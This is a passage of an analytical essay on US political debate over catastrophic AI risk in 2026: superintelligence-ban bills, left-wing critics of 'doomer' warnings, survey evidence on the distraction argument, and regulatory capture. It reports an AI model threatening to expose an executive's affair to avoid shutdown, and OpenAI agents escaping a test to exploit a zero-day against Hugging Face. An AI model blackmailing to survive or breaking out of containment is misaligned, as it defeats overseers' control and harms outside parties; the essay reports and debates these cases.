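The Republicans with the most power to act on the warnings have done little so far. Hawley's bill went to the Senate commerce committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day he introduced it. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's page on the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, showed no further action. Cruz himself speaks of catastrophic risk, and a bill about it has been in his committee for most of a year, but he may prefer legislation of his own. In the House, Johnson scheduled a vote on the energy costs of data centres and gave no sign of planning anything broader. When Hawley argued for liability on 30 September, his Republican colleagues Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed competition with China.

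The group has had more success in reaching conservative audiences. Bannon's podcast is one example. Another is The Blaze, the outlet Beck founded, which told its readers in September that "both sides of the political aisle have the same fear". *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project in July to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. A budget that large suggests that Public First Action does not think conservatives are already convinced.

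Other conservatives say the movement is not really theirs. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) called Humans First's conservative label "a lie". Townhall relied on a Fox News review of incorporation records, which listed staff of the Center for AI Safety as the group's first employees. The center had also lent Humans First its start-up money. Fox reported thin crowds at five of the group's protests against data centres in July, and one local organiser was a Green Party chapter.

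Townhall is hostile to the group, and a loan does not show that the group's conservative members are insincere. The group's president, Amy Kremer, has supported Trump since 2016. But the money matters when judging how independent these conservative efforts are of one another. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2025 statement, the declaration and the assembly, and one of its staff signed the Humans First letter. Bannon took part in all four. These seemingly separate conservative revolts are largely the work of two AI safety non-profits and a small circle of activists.

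Humans First has since moved closer to Bannon's position on China. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" platform that calls for export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The platform makes it harder to argue that the group is a left-wing front, but it also moves the group further from the treaty that Sanders wants.

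## Democratic officials: from caution to taking up the warnings

Sanders, who wants that treaty, is an independent but caucuses with the Democrats. In September 2026 he and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The party's leaders in Congress asked for much less, and other Democrats wrote narrower bills, several of them with Republicans. All of these politicians treat advanced AI as dangerous, but they disagree about how dangerous it is and whether the government should stop development before anyone has found a specific threat.

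### How Sanders reached the ban

Sanders was already using the risk of catastrophe as one of his arguments in March, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Its first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences". But that law would also have to protect workers, privacy and civil rights, so a senator could support the moratorium without believing that AI could cause extinction.

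In June, Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed a fund that would give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. At the time he warned about jobs, privacy and mental health, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The fund is awkward to combine with a ban, because much of these companies' value depends on products they have yet to build. A government with a half stake would lose money by stopping the work. Sanders could reply that public shareholders would at least be able to vote for caution.

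He put loss of control first on 3 September, when he and Casar announced the ban. The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited the July attack by OpenAI's agents and quoted messages between the agents, including "We should obey collective". It also cited researchers' use of AI to create new viruses and warned of bioweapons that might kill tens of millions of people. The viruses are evidence about misuse rather than loss of control, and both they and the attack fall far short of showing that AI could kill everyone.

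Sanders has warned of disasters of very different sizes. On 23 September, when he and Casar unveiled the bill, he called AI an existential threat to humanity. The same day, he also worried about a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These outcomes differ by billions of deaths, and a permanent ban is much easier to justify if the risk is the largest of them.

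In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders warned that AI threatened "the very future existence of the human race". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that he also conceded his critics might be right and AI might turn out well without safeguards, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry".

This is the best argument for his position, because it doesn't require extinction to be likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause delays new medicines by two years and that those medicines would have saved a million lives a year. The delay then leads to 2 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so on average the pause saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points (2 million/8 billion). That is a small reduction, but the chance of extinction might not fall at all if the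 most dangerous work simply moved to another country.

Sanders's comparisons in the speech are less convincing. He said the public would be outraged by a toy that killed children, and health inspectors would shut a restaurant that made its customers sick. In both cases the authorities act after people get hurt, so the comparisons suit R Street's approach to AI better than they suit a ban. Casar's complaint that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" is a better comparison for the bill, since a food truck usually needs a permit before it opens.

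### What the bill would ban

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The version of 23 September covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's copy of their press release. Companies arguably already sell models that match people at a broad range of tasks, so the later wording is harder to apply to today's products. It still doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or the best expert.

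A system would also count as superintelligence if it were capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. It might meet this test through exceptional skill in one area, such as designing pathogens. Officials can't safely test for this capability directly, so the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which they could test for. These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Read literally, the capacity to deceive humans would cover a chatbot that can bluff at poker, so the scope of the ban would depend heavily on how officials interpreted the list.

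Sanders and Casar describe the ban as permanent, so it would apply even if researchers learned to control such a system. The 2025 statement that Bannon signed, by contrast, set conditions for lifting the ban.

For other advanced AI, the bill would impose a pause until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit a plan to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before deploying it. The department would monitor the most capable systems at every stage. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. These powers would give officials authority over a company's internal tests, where the July attack began, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill restricts only release.

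People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The threat of prison gives executives a personal reason to be careful, which a company's liability alone may not. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

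The pause is politically vulnerable because it would end when the department issued its rules, and the president would nominate the department's head. Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His appointee could end the pause quickly by issuing weak rules. If the Senate refused to confirm anyone, the pause might instead last far longer than intended.

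Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill remains in committee, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January.

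### Stopping first or waiting for evidence

Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer responded to the September warnings more cautiously. On 14 September he demanded a classified briefing for senators on the testing of frontier AI, China's access to advanced chips and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said lawmakers needed to "act urgently". Senators could have supported both requests even if they found extinction far-fetched.

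Two governors seen as possible presidential candidates also acted that month. Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Sanders and his allies wanted the party's 2028 field to go further. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that they saw the ban as a top priority for potential candidates.

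Some of the narrower bills in Congress are still strict. In July Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced a bill that would have a federal standards agency develop ways to find and control AI agents. They cited the attack on Hugging Face.

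Trahan may find catastrophe as credible as Casar does, but her bill lets development continue unless the government finds an imminent danger. His bill stops development until the government has rules, and after that requires official approval for it to proceed.

Trahan's approach depends much less on defining superintelligence in advance, and it has Republican support, which improves its chances of passing. Its weakness is the word "imminent", because the government would have to notice the danger in time. Sanders's office said that OpenAI itself took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. If a much more capable system escaped, two weeks might be too long.

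Casar argued that other industries do not set safety standards according to their own tolerance for risk. Sanders's office pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to pause or stop if their technology outran their safeguards. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Phillips (2026) reported in *Call Me A Radical* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. This is evidence that companies sometimes slow down voluntarily, but Anthropic chose the length of the delay and its rivals didn't have to match it.

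Democrats who prefer to talk about present harms also have good reasons. Higher electricity bills and damage to children's mental health are easier to measure than the chance of extinction, so voters can judge whether a law has helped. Concern about AI's environmental impact rose sharply over the past year, especially among Democrats. Some academics and activists on the left go further and call extinction talk a distraction, but an official can put present harms first without holding that view. Rules that force companies to test their products and pay for damage would also create expertise that the government could use against larger dangers. Some other remedies, such as a cap on electricity prices, would not make the models any less dangerous.

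Other Democrats worry about falling behind China. Mark Warner of Virginia has argued that the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing that race, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reported that he introduced a bill on AI risk management and security before the midterms with fellow Democratic senators Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. The economic case for this position is that AI could bring large benefits, which even Casar accepts. He said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs and stressed that his bill would not pause all AI.

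Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct American officials to seek such agreements, but the pause would not depend on them. Sanders defended the plan by recalling that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But that treaty bound both countries, so it is a better precedent for an agreement with China than for an American pause that precedes one. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which would probably be easier to negotiate.

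### Extinction and the power of billionaires

Democrats who have taken up the warnings often combine them with an attack on wealth. In a video on 15 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, Common Dreams reported. "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place," he said. He cited the risk of losing control of AI, which he said worried the people building it. He then accused Trump of an "implicit deal" in which technology investors paid for his campaign in return for a free hand on AI.

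Such a deal could help explain why Congress has passed so little, but it would not be evidence that AI is dangerous, since companies with a harmless product would also pay to avoid regulation. The accusation also doesn't fit everyone. For example, Musk spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024 but supported Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Van Hollen became more specific in November, while challenging Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats. He asked Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors without people being able to intervene. CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action* quoted him saying this "could put us all at risk". Casar says his bill targets the same process.

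A ban on recursive self-improvement would be narrower than a ban on superintelligence, and it would address the mechanism that many of the researchers fear most. It would still be hard to enforce, because AI already helps engineers write code and officials would have to decide when that help becomes automation. In the same message, Van Hollen called AI's rapid development "great for the billionaire class but extremely dangerous for humanity" and also raised electricity bills, privacy and harm to workers. Including these concerns alongside loss of control may make it easier for other Democrats to support him.

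Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, put even more weight on corruption. In a television interview on 14 September, he said that AI company heads should testify before Congress immediately and that inspectors should visit their laboratories. He emphasised the threat of people using AI for bioterrorism. According to The Daily Beast's *Rising Dem Star Gives Damning One-Word Verdict on Trump*, he called Trump "compromised" because Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. A family's financial interest is a good reason to trust the president's reassurances less, but it does not make them false.

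Ossoff won re-election in November by 59% to 41%, in a state Trump had carried two years earlier. The Nation's *Jon Ossoff Showed Democrats How to Channel Voters’ Anger* reported that he repeated his campaign's themes of corruption and corporate power in his victory speech. At a rally in Savannah, he had talked about grocery prices, health insurance and hours wasted on the phone with banks. Voters could agree with all of this without having an opinion on whether AI might kill everyone.

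Most of these speeches attack billionaires without changing the claim about the technology itself. Sanders says AI might escape human control, and adds that its owners are too greedy to be careful. If he is right about the owners, the danger is greater, because they will take risks that others would refuse. Bannon also complains about these executives, but replacing them would not make the technology controllable. Casar's warning about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI" combines two dangers that need different remedies, since choosing the right humans would help only with the first.

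In an October essay for The Atlantic, Sanders instead argued that the richest men in Silicon Valley are prepared to let machines replace humanity as masters of the planet, according to Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the essay. He cited Altman's 2017 prediction that people would either merge with machines or become an evolutionary branch that dies out. He also cited Musk's comparison of humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's operating system, and the investor Peter Thiel's hesitation when asked whether he wanted humanity to survive.

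On this account, some leaders of AI companies would accept extinction or even want it, so it would no longer be just an accident that careless companies failed to prevent. The evidence for that is thin. Altman presented merging with machines as probably the best outcome available, and a joke about bootloaders doesn't show that anyone plans extinction. The quotations support the weaker charge that some powerful people are strangely relaxed about the end of human dominance. The bill doesn't depend on either charge, because it would forbid any person or entity from building superintelligence, including a public laboratory run by people Sanders trusts.

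## Critics on the left who call the warnings hype

At the end of April 2026, Sanders hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI", where he said the human race could lose control of the technology. Some of the harshest criticism came from people who dislike the AI companies as much as he does. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), co-wrote the book *The AI Con*. They played and criticized clips of the panel in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast (Bender and Hanna, 2026). Hanna said she was disappointed to see Sanders going "deeper and deeper into the doomer space".

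These critics make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the warnings are false or greatly exaggerated. The second, usually called the distraction argument, is that the warnings crowd out concern for people AI is harming now. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, warnings of a real danger of extinction might still draw attention away from exploited workers.

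### The reply to the pause letter

The critics had set out most of their case by March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that Bender wrote with colleagues including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google. All three objected to the letter. In a joint reply on the website of DAIR (2023), the institute Gebru founded, they welcomed a few of the letter's requests, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

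They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. Companies, they wrote, were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their products, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. Their reply described harm to immigrants at automated borders, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, and artists whose work companies had taken. It asked that such people have a say in what gets built. Mitchell, who by then worked at Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

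The letter mentioned propaganda and the automation of jobs, so the accusation that it ignored present harms is overstated. The criticism applies more to its main request, a pause on training new models, which would have done very little about products already on sale.

DAIR attributed the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that decisions today should give heavy weight to the interests of people who may live in the far future. Longtermism may explain why some people first took up the subject, but people can worry about the current warnings without accepting it. Coxon's warning was about this decade, and most of the people who would die are alive now.

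The critics' strongest argument is about responsibility. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people trust chatbots too much and treats software as if it made its own decisions. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," and wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products do. Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, made a similar point on the podcast. When Sanders compared AI to nuclear weapons, she replied that nobody debating nuclear weapons talks as though the bombs make decisions.

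The critics also object to who gets to speak. If AI is dangerous and only its makers understand it, they look like the obvious people to oversee it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay from autumn 2026, complained that the industry sets the terms of the debate and that reporters believed Coxon and his colleague Hubinger because they build the technology. It quoted Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". This criticism is partly about journalism, and it is fair, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society.

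### Danger as advertising

In September 2026, Richard Seymour made the commercial version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*. He argued that when insiders warn that their products could wipe out humanity, they are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The magazine added that the warnings had not hurt business.

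The claim that the warnings are marketing is plausible for some of them. The ability to find unknown flaws in software makes a model both dangerous and more valuable to customers. The claim is less plausible for warnings about loss of control, because nobody wants to buy an agent that ignores instructions. The warnings may also be bad marketing. *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, from the news site Straight Arrow, quotes a commentator who blames the backlash against AI and the protests against data centres on executives who keep calling their own products dangerous.

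Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, pointed out that executives in other harmful industries, such as tobacco and energy, have generally played down the risks of their products. The researchers also doubted that talk of extinction caused the investment boom, in which funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation, and that it might also explain why more people began to worry about extinction.

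The charge of marketing also applies only to people with something to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers, and Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. A warning meant to impress investors may still be correct, so the charge is at most a reason to ask for evidence from someone else.

### Whether the warnings are exaggerated

Bender and Hanna give reasons to think the warnings are false. They describe AI agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" that companies have connected to other software. Bender thinks superintelligence will never happen. A year before the Sanders episode, Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, called a scenario in which AI matches human abilities by 2027 "elaborate science fiction".

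They are especially critical of how companies measure progress. When David Krueger, who expects superintelligence within years, said on the panel that AI progress kept exceeding expectations, Hanna replied that high scores on coding tests do not show that a system can do a programmer's job. Bender added that the test problems may have been in the training data, which the companies keep secret. Bender was also unimpressed by an experiment in which a model threatened to reveal an executive's affair after being told that it would be shut down. In her view, the chatbot was continuing a piece of interactive fiction that Anthropic had written with it.

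These are good objections to doubtful test scores and fiction, but they don't apply to what happened two months later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI said its models had found and exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. Bender had described agents as taking "random actions", but hundreds of them coordinated over six days, which is hard to call random, and the damage is the same whether or not the models understood anything.

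The attack still has little bearing on extinction, where the dispute is mostly about the future. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, but rarely about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed on the current state of the technology but not on how fast it would improve or whether people could recover from its failures.

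Bender and Hanna are unusual in also disputing what the technology can do now. That part of their case is easier to test, and the July attack counts against it. The attack doesn't refute their doubts about superintelligence. Hanna objected that a forecast of a 60% chance that AI would build its own successors by the end of 2028 was pulled out of nowhere. Nobody has a track record that would settle the matter.

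But Maréchal overstated her case when she claimed an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the fear of extinction is "cuckoo". In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Even if that estimate is badly wrong, it is incompatible with the consensus she described.

### The distraction argument

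The claim that the warnings distract people from present harms has support well beyond the left. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, the editors of the journal *Nature* called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive" and asked for action on "actual risks" instead.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument step by step. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet. The second is that these effects distract people from the harms AI causes today.

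They found little support for either premise. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the argument predicts. They also noted that a government can attend to both problems, and that rules for today's products might reduce later dangers too. They conceded that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the assessment is not neutral, and a few examples from one year cannot rule out a broader shift.

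Bender complained that Schumer had devoted one of his nine Senate forums on AI entirely to existential risk, though that left eight for other subjects. Hanna complained that Sanders now mentions data centres and labour only as asides. That may have been true on the panel, but Sanders's moratorium on data centres and his AI wealth fund dealt largely with present harms.

### Testing distraction in a survey

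The main experimental test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, recruited through Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

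Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines would differ between groups only in subject.

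Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely each kind was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses. If the distraction argument is right about ordinary people, participants who read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

The headlines did make extinction seem more credible. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The effects on ratings of immediate harms were mixed:

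| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and some would have looked significant by chance.

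Only one of the seven estimates is negative. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, and the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. This is the best evidence for distraction in the experiments, but the third study did not reproduce it. The third study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points around its estimate of +0.11, so a fall of 0.42 among Americans looks unlikely. Half of the second study's participants were British, and the headlines might have affected them differently.

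Participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely. The article gives no results by party, so Republicans and Democrats might still differ. A fall among Republicans and a rise among Democrats could produce an average near zero.

### What five headlines cannot show

Bender and Gebru were mostly worried about years of coverage, and about what regulators, journalists and funders choose to work on. The experiments measured the effect of reading a few headlines once. By 2024 many people in the control group would also have already heard warnings about extinction, so if those had distracted them, reading five more headlines might have made little further difference.

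The ratings are also a poor measure of priorities. A respondent can give every harm a 9 out of 10, but a Senate committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the first two studies, which would be closer to what the critics mean, but their conclusion about distraction is based on the separate ratings.

Describing the result to the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support that stronger conclusion only for the concerns of individual readers.

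*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, still treats as contested whether attention to extinction distracts from present harms. It sets the experiments against the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, and concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulation remain unresolved. To settle this, researchers would have to count things like hearings, grants and enforcement cases over several years and check whether work on present harms fell when attention to extinction rose.

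Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, argued that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. Concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If extinction barely mobilises people, warnings about it probably aren't drawing many activists away from other causes. But the research also supports the critics' focus on present harms, which may be a better way to get voters to demand regulation, whatever one thinks about extinction.

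### After the attack on Hugging Face

The attack did not persuade the best-known critics. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she called the attack a story about "OpenAI's lack of responsibility". She said that basic engineering practices could have prevented it, and that the talk of rogue machines absolves the company while making its models look "extremely powerful and unstoppable".

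Others outside the industry agreed about the framing. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that self-serving hype after the breach would steer regulators towards the wrong fixes. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* still took this view after OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports in August.

Gebru didn't change her mind either. On 1 October she told the broadcaster Amy Goodman that the heads of AI companies are the real existential risk (Goodman 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). She also accused the companies of seeking rules that would favour them. A month later, the host of *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran 2026) asked whether the "apocalyptic storyline" was a marketing scheme, and she spoke about the environmental damage from data centres.

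Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, moved somewhat in the other direction. He had once seen value in resisting descriptions of AI as if it were a person, because they can excuse the people who build it. After OpenAI's models hacked a partner, he argued that companies are responsible for their models and that the models are "not fully under the control of their makers". He called the idea that the attack was a marketing stunt "ridiculous", since OpenAI took days to notice it and the police became involved. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

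His position is compatible with most of what Khlaaf said, because engineers can be negligent with a system that is also dangerous. He and Khlaaf differ on whether better engineering would be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argued that the agents were in some sense following OpenAI's instruction to solve the problem, and that this is how misaligned AI behaves. If so, better test environments would contain the agents for a while, but more capable agents would keep looking for ways out. Khlaaf's explanation would be much harder to defend if agents escaped from an environment that independent engineers had inspected and approved.

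## The charge that AI companies warn in order to shape regulation

Timnit Gebru has accused AI companies of seeking rules that would favour them, a complaint that investors and Republican officials also make. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public come to serve the firms they regulate, for example by keeping smaller rivals out. On this account, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis talk about extinction because frightened politicians will pass laws that only large companies can afford to obey. Nobody can observe these executives' motives directly, but one can work out which laws would benefit them and whether they have supported those laws.

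### How a costly rule can profit a large company

A company can gain from a law that costs it money if the law hurts its rivals more. Many compliance costs are fixed, meaning they are about the same for companies of any size. An outside audit of a model, for example, may cost as much for a firm with a thousand customers as for one with a million.

Suppose a large AI company has revenue of $10 billion a year and a small one has revenue of $100 million, of which $15 million is profit. Congress then requires every developer to run safety tests that cost $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of the large company's revenue and 20% of the small one's. The small company closes because the tests cost more than its profit. Half of its business, worth $50 million a year, goes to the large company. Extra customers cost little to serve, so the large company keeps $30 million of this as profit. After paying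 for the tests, it is $10 million a year better off.

The size of the cost matters. If the tests cost $10 million, the small company would survive and the large one would have spent the money for nothing. If they cost $40 million, the small company would close, but the large one would still lose $10 million overall. The large company gains only when

$$\pi < C < m \times s \times R$$

where $C$ is the cost of compliance for each company, $\pi$ is the small company's profit, $R$ is its revenue, $s$ is the share of that revenue that moves to the large company, and $m$ is the share of the extra revenue that the large company keeps as profit. Here the cost has to fall between $15 million and $30 million. With ten such rivals the upper limit would be $300 million, because the large company would pay for its tests once and take customers from all ten.

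Congress could remove the advantage by exempting small developers or by making the cost proportional to revenue. At 0.2% of revenue, the small company would pay $200,000 and stay in business, while the large company would pay $20 million and gain no competitive advantage. So two laws with the same safety tests can have opposite effects on competition.

Some rules could shut out rivals even if compliance cost nothing. Several companies publish open models, which anyone can download and run. If a law required developers to be able to shut down every copy of their models, a company that kept its model on its own servers could comply easily, but one that had published its model could not.

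### Baptists and bootleggers

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described the politics of such laws. He recalled joining a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

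Yandle illustrated his theory with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they close legal competitors. The Baptists supply a public reason for a law that also makes the bootleggers money. The theory doesn't require the two groups to conspire, and it doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol.

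Yandle also argued that regulators like simple rules that apply to everyone, because such rules are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. These rules often impose high fixed costs, so a regulator could help large companies without intending to.

Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in June 2023, in an essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone, and the bootleggers are people who would profit from restrictions on it. He argued that the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which supporters presented as a way to deal with "too big to fail" banks. He pointed out that those banks had since grown much larger. But they might have grown just as much without the law, so this is weak evidence that the law helped them.

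The following month Andreessen said on a podcast that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", Fortune (2023) reported. He thought they wanted a market that nobody could enter without "fleets of lawyers". He proposed letting large companies and start-ups build AI as fast as they could, and putting no barriers in the way of open-source developers, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*.

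Andreessen conceded in his essay that people's arguments need an answer even after their motives are exposed. He answered that AI is only mathematics and code, so it has no goals and will no more decide to kill people than a toaster will. OpenAI's agents have since weakened that argument. They are also mathematics and code, but they broke out of a test and attacked a company without anyone telling them to. He then returned to motives and described AI safety researchers as people "paid to be doomers". By that standard his own essay is also less credible, since his firm makes money when lightly regulated start-ups grow.

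### Who makes the charge, and what they want from it

Two computer scientists made the charge in October 2023. One of them, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and taught Altman at Stanford, accused the largest technology companies of spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring on strict rules, Business Insider reported. OODA Loop quoted him as saying that some of these companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source".

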